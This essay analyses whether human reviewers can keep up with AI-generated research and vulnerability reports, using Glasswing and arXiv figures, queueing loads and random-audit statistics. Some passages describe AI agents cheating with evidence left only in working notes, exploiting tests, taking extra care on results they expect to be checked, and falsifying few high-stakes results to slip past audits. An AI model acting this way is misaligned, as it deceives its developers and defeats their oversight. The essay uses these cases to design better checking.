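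The figure of 217 probably understates the number of fixes, since Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026) counts 629 flaws patched by the same date. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) noted a similar gap in September, when the dashboard showed 421 patches and the ledger 202 fixes. The gap matters for his main criticism because VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports only 15 new fixes in two months, while the dashboard's count rose by 208 over about the same period. Cornelißen (2026) also points out in *Glasswing* that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data.

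The backlog grew even by Anthropic's higher count. In May, according to dashboard figures quoted on the security mailing list Openwall (2026), maintainers had received 1,596 reports and patched 97 of the flaws. By November they had received 5,087 reports. Over that period, reports arrived more than six times as fast as patches, and the number of unpatched flaws tripled to 4,458. Some of this backlog reflects the normal time it takes to patch a flaw, and the share patched doubled from 6% to 12%.

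A longer queue of unchecked candidates had formed before the reports went out. Claude had produced 37,966 candidates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as every distinct crash or suspected vulnerability before anyone checks it. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, and Anthropic had sent another 3,225 to maintainers without that review. About 28,000 had been neither reviewed nor sent. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes the company as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". The new service moves that work to maintainers, who can request a scan and sort through the results themselves.

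The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the candidates they reviewed. But the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from the new service as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine, according to VulnCheck. These reports had not gone through the firms' review. The firms also use a looser standard, since they count a real bug as valid even if someone has already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it. A backlog can therefore look better or worse depending on what counts as a successful check.

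arXiv's overload involves a much lighter kind of checking. Its moderators decide whether a paper is suitable to post, and do not try to establish whether it is correct. In September 2026 they received 40,363 submissions, almost twice as many as two years earlier, and these generated nearly 9,000 support tickets. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, announced a limit of two papers a month per submitter from 1 October, as a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its tools. Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

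That is a rise of 4.4%, but October is a day longer than September, so submissions per day rose by only about 1%. One month is too short to show whether the cap slowed the growth, but it was unlikely to reduce the total much. The cap applies to the person who submits a paper, so co-authors can take turns, as the blogger telescoper (2026) noted. Few researchers write enough papers to reach the cap. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*, found that only 0.49% of authors in mathematics had ten or more submissions in the first eight months of 2026, when the cap would have allowed 16.

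### A trillion tokens a day

Automated researchers could produce far more text than either group has had to deal with. In June 2026 Lermen estimated how much, using tokens, the words and pieces of words that language models write. He imagines 10,000 agents that each produce 1,000 tokens a second:

10,000 × 1,000 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 0.9 trillion tokens a day

A thousand people reading 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week can read 600 million words a week, or about 86 million a day. The agents would write roughly 10,000 times as much. Lermen assumes that the number of agents grows with the world's AI computing capacity, which has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, by September 2030 the agents would write about a million times as much as the thousand people could read.

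The arithmetic is right, and even with a tenth as many agents, each running at a tenth of the speed, there would still be 100 times too much to read. But a reviewer has to judge claims, and most tokens are not claims. Anthropic's model used 14 million output tokens to find the core of its 3-SAT algorithm. Reading them at Lermen's speed would take about 700 hours, counting a token as three-quarters of a word. Szeider compared the formal statement of OpenAI's rival result with its paper within a day.

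The overload is much smaller if we count results instead of tokens. If every result took 14 million tokens, a trillion tokens a day would yield about 71,000 results. At two hours each, checking them would take 143,000 hours. A thousand full-time reviewers supply about 5,700 hours a day, averaged over the week, so they would have about 25 times as much work as they could do, instead of 10,000 times. The figure of 25 is a rough guess, because routine experiments may need far fewer tokens than a famous open problem, while failed attempts use tokens without producing anything to check.

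The length of a result is also a poor guide to how long it takes to check. Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) note in *Managing Verification Debt* that a short answer can introduce an assumption that takes days to investigate, while a long summary of familiar material may be easy to assess.

Lermen's count is more useful for monitoring how the agents behave. An agent that cheats may leave evidence only in its working notes, and there would be too many notes for people to read, so another AI has to read them. Lermen doubts that this will be enough, because future models may reason in ways that people and monitors can't read, and people tend to stop double-checking once the first few rounds have come out right.

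### The load on reviewers

A better estimate starts from the number of results. Let N be the results produced in a year, f the share that people select for checking, h the hours each check takes, and H the hours that reviewers have available in a year. Then

load = N × f × h / H

**If the load stays above 1, the backlog grows without limit.** With 10,000 reviewer hours and a load of 1.5, another 5,000 hours of unfinished work pile up every year. A load just below 1 also causes trouble, because results do not arrive evenly. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, with one reviewer and random arrivals and checking times, the average wait before a check begins is

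h × load / (1 − load)

For two-hour checks, the wait is eight working hours at a load of 0.8 and 38 at a load of 0.95. A larger team has shorter waits, but it still needs some spare capacity if a deployment decision depends on quick answers.

Checking all 1,601 methods from Anthropic's August study would take about 3,200 hours, or 1.7 years of one person's work, assuming two hours per method. The agents that developed the methods worked for at most 2,400 hours in total. At the hourly rates Anthropic gave for people and agents, the checking would cost $480,000 and the agents' work less than $10,000. Checking only 10% of the methods would take one person 320 hours, or eight weeks.

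The next table shows how the load on 20 full-time reviewers, who together work 36,800 hours a year, changes if a developer repeats a study of this size more often.

| Studies a year | Methods a year | Load if people check all | Load if they check 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 19,212 | 1.04 | 0.10 |
| 52 | 83,252 | 4.5 | 0.45 |
| 365 | 584,365 | 32 | 3.2 |

A study every day is plausible, since each agent in the August study ran for no more than 48 hours. If output grew 3.3-fold a year, like computing capacity, a team with a load of 0.45 would reach a load of 1 in eight months. Halving the time per check would delay this by another seven months. The reviewer pool grows much more slowly, so in the long run either people have to check a smaller share of the output or the developer has to limit what its agents produce.

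Checking fewer results works only if people choose them well. Celik and Al-Hashimi suggest checking whatever the next important decision depends on, and recording which claims rest on which assumptions. Unchecked ideas do little harm while researchers are exploring, but they become what the two call verification debt once someone builds on them. In the August study, only the ten winning methods were candidates for further use. Spending a 40-hour week on each would take 400 hours, the same as spending two and a half hours on each of 160 methods. The winners also need closer checking than the rest, because a method can win through luck or by exploiting the test.

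### Random auditing

Checking the most important results doesn't show how reliable the rest are. For that, reviewers can check a random sample, as financial auditors do. If a share p of all results is wrong, the chance that n independent checks find no error is

(1 − p)ⁿ

This is just under 5% when p is 1% and n is 300. So 300 checks without an error put the error rate below about 1% with 95% confidence, as in the earlier test of a checker on known failures. With one error in the 300 checks, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

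The sample does not have to grow with the output, which is the best answer to Lermen's estimate. At two hours each, 300 checks take 600 hours whether the agents have produced 10,000 results or ten million. But the audit limits the rate of errors, not their number, so an error rate of one per cent would still mean 100,000 wrong results out of ten million.

The sample has to be random. Someone other than the agents should draw it after the results are final, so that the agents can't take extra care over the results that people will check. The checks also have to find the errors. In Redwood Research's audit experiment, people fully identified only 17% of the planted flaws they encountered. If reviewers catch 17% of errors, 300 checks that find no errors show only that the true error rate is below about 6%. Epoch AI's early review of a random sample of FrontierMath problems also missed most of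 the errors.

Rare but serious errors are much harder to catch this way. If one result in 10,000 contains an error that could lead a company to deploy a dangerous model, 300 random checks have only a 3% chance of including one. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 checks that find no such error, or 60,000 hours at two hours each. The 20 reviewers in the table would need more than a year and a half. An agent trying to deceive its developers would also have reason to falsify very few results and choose the ones that matter most. Reviewers therefore have to check every result on which a major safety decision depends, even if an audit of the rest finds no errors.

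Errors that many results share cause two different problems. One is statistical. To save time, reviewers might pick ten projects at random and check 30 results from each. If an error in a project affects all its results, they have in effect made ten checks and not 300, and ten clean checks show only that the error rate is below 26%. Survey statisticians use a formula for cases in between. With n checks, m of them from each project, and a correlation c between errors in the same project, the sample is worth roughly

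n / (1 + (m − 1)c)

independent checks. Even a correlation of 0.1 reduces the 300 checks to about 77, which raises the limit from 1% to nearly 4%. Drawing each result separately from the whole output avoids this problem, but reviewers then have to get to know many more projects.

Changing how the sample is drawn doesn't solve the second problem. If every study uses the same flawed honesty test, and reviewers accept that test too, all 300 checks will pass. More checks of the same kind won't help, so someone has to examine the test itself. A map of dependencies like Celik and Al-Hashimi's would show which assumptions support the most results. Spending 200 hours on an assumption behind 5,000 results could be more valuable than checking another 100 of them. A clean audit is also weak evidence about the next generation of agents, since a new model may introduce a new error into everything it produces.

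### Economic models of reviewing

The load formula treats the number of results and the reviewers' time as fixed, but in practice authors and reviewers both respond to how much checking goes on. Several economic models from 2026 are attempts to predict these responses.

You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, start from essentially the same formula. They divide the rate of new claims, multiplied by the cost of checking each one, by reviewers' capacity. When the load exceeds 1, their reviewers do not build up a backlog. They check a share q = 1/load of the papers and judge the others by signs such as benchmark scores and polished writing. If r is the variance of the errors in those judgements divided by the variance of the papers' true value, the correlation between a paper's score and its true value is

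1 / √(1 + (1 − q)²r)

At a load of 4.5, reviewers check 22% of papers, and the correlation is 0.79 if r is 1 and 0.54 if r is 4. This formula treats every score as a mix of checking and guesswork. If reviewers instead fully check some papers and guess about the others, the squared term drops out and the correlations fall to 0.75 and 0.49, so the model slightly overstates them.

It also predicts that authors, who divide their effort between getting things right and looking good, gain more from looking good the less often anyone checks. If checks are rare enough, authors stop putting any effort into getting things right. This can happen while scores still track quality fairly well, so a journal's good reputation doesn't show that it is safe.

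Achim (2026), in *The Verification Bottleneck*, reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. In his model, researchers know how good their work is, but the editor sees only how ambitious it is (its scope). Ambitious work used to be hard to produce, so weaker researchers seldom attempted it and editors could use scope to decide where to direct scrutiny. AI makes such work easy to imitate. To keep telling weaker researchers from stronger ones, the editor has to demand ever larger projects, and eventually reviewers don't have enough time to check all the extra material.

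The editor then has to treat strong and weak work more alike, so more of the reviewers' time goes to weak papers. In the model, reviewers volunteer because they want to contribute to science, so they offer less time as each hour achieves less. Past a certain point, making papers easier to produce no longer increases the amount of verified knowledge and may reduce it, even if the editor makes the best possible decisions.

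This conflicts with the simple overload account in two ways. The number of researchers in the model is fixed, so verified knowledge can fall without a surge in papers. If the editor could see quality directly, making papers easier to produce would never reduce verified knowledge or reviewers' time, and might increase both, but in the load formula more output always means more load unless people check a smaller share of it. If Achim is right, a cap like arXiv's addresses only part of the problem, and better information about which papers deserve attention would help more.

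He cites some evidence for his mechanism. One study found that sophisticated writing, which used to go with a better chance of publication, goes with a worse chance in papers written with AI help. In a large submission system, people accepted 43% of review invitations in 2018 but only 22% in 2024. However, invitations more than doubled over eight years, so the total number of acceptances may not have fallen. That fits a fixed supply of reviewers at least as well as it fits reviewers withdrawing.

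Other models are closer to the idea of overload but differ on how serious it is. In Achim's summary, Bergstrom and Gross describe how extra submissions make reviews less accurate, which in turn attracts more submissions. Lopez-Lira and Seyfi find that well-chosen submission fees can prevent the losses from an AI-driven surge in submissions. Achim also finds that fees can help, and that cheaper production makes society better off in a market where researchers pay for the reviewing they use.

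All these models describe journals, which can't control how much authors write or see how they did the work. An AI developer can limit how many results its agents submit, charge each research team's budget for reviewers' time, and keep complete logs. For crisp tasks, where reviewers can learn most of what matters from logs and tests, the developer's situation is close to Achim's favourable case. For fuzzy tasks it may be closer to the bad one, because an agent that has learned to please reviewers can produce an impressive safety argument as easily as a sound one.

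### The least known input

A developer can count its results and its reviewers' hours, and it chooses what share of the results to check. The hours per check, h, are much less certain. The two-hour figure above is an assumption chosen for convenience. Redwood gave its auditors 90 minutes per project, First Proof's reviewers spent at least 1.2 days on each solution, and METR's assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic took 28 person-weeks. These are different kinds of research checking, and the longest took about 750 times as long as the shortest.

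Time alone is also the wrong measure, because a quick check can miss most errors. You et al. therefore divide the resources a check uses by how decisive its evidence is, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the share of flaws found is used as a rough measure of decisiveness, one of Redwood's 90-minute audits would count the same as a check of nearly nine hours that found every flaw. At nearly nine hours per method, checking the 1,601 methods would take about 14,000 hours instead of 3,200.

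Existing surveys don't show how much checking automated research would need. In one that Achim cites, 46% of the scientists who said AI saved them time spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output. The survey relies on the scientists' own estimates and doesn't measure how many errors they missed.

An experiment could measure h directly. Researchers would take a set of studies, plant flaws in half of them, and randomly give each reviewer one, two, four or eight hours per study. They would record how many flaws the reviewers found and how often they objected to sound work. Twenty reviewers working for two weeks could complete about 425 checks, or just over 100 at each time limit. With about 50 flawed studies at each limit, the detection rates would be accurate to within roughly 14 percentage points. That is enough to show whether eight hours is much better than one, but not whether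 it is slightly better than four.

The researchers should run the experiment separately for crisp and fuzzy results, and with and without AI help, because an average across these conditions would describe none of them well. If detection levels off at 40% however long people spend, giving reviewers more hours won't solve the problem, and a developer would need different reviewers, better tools or research that is easier to check.
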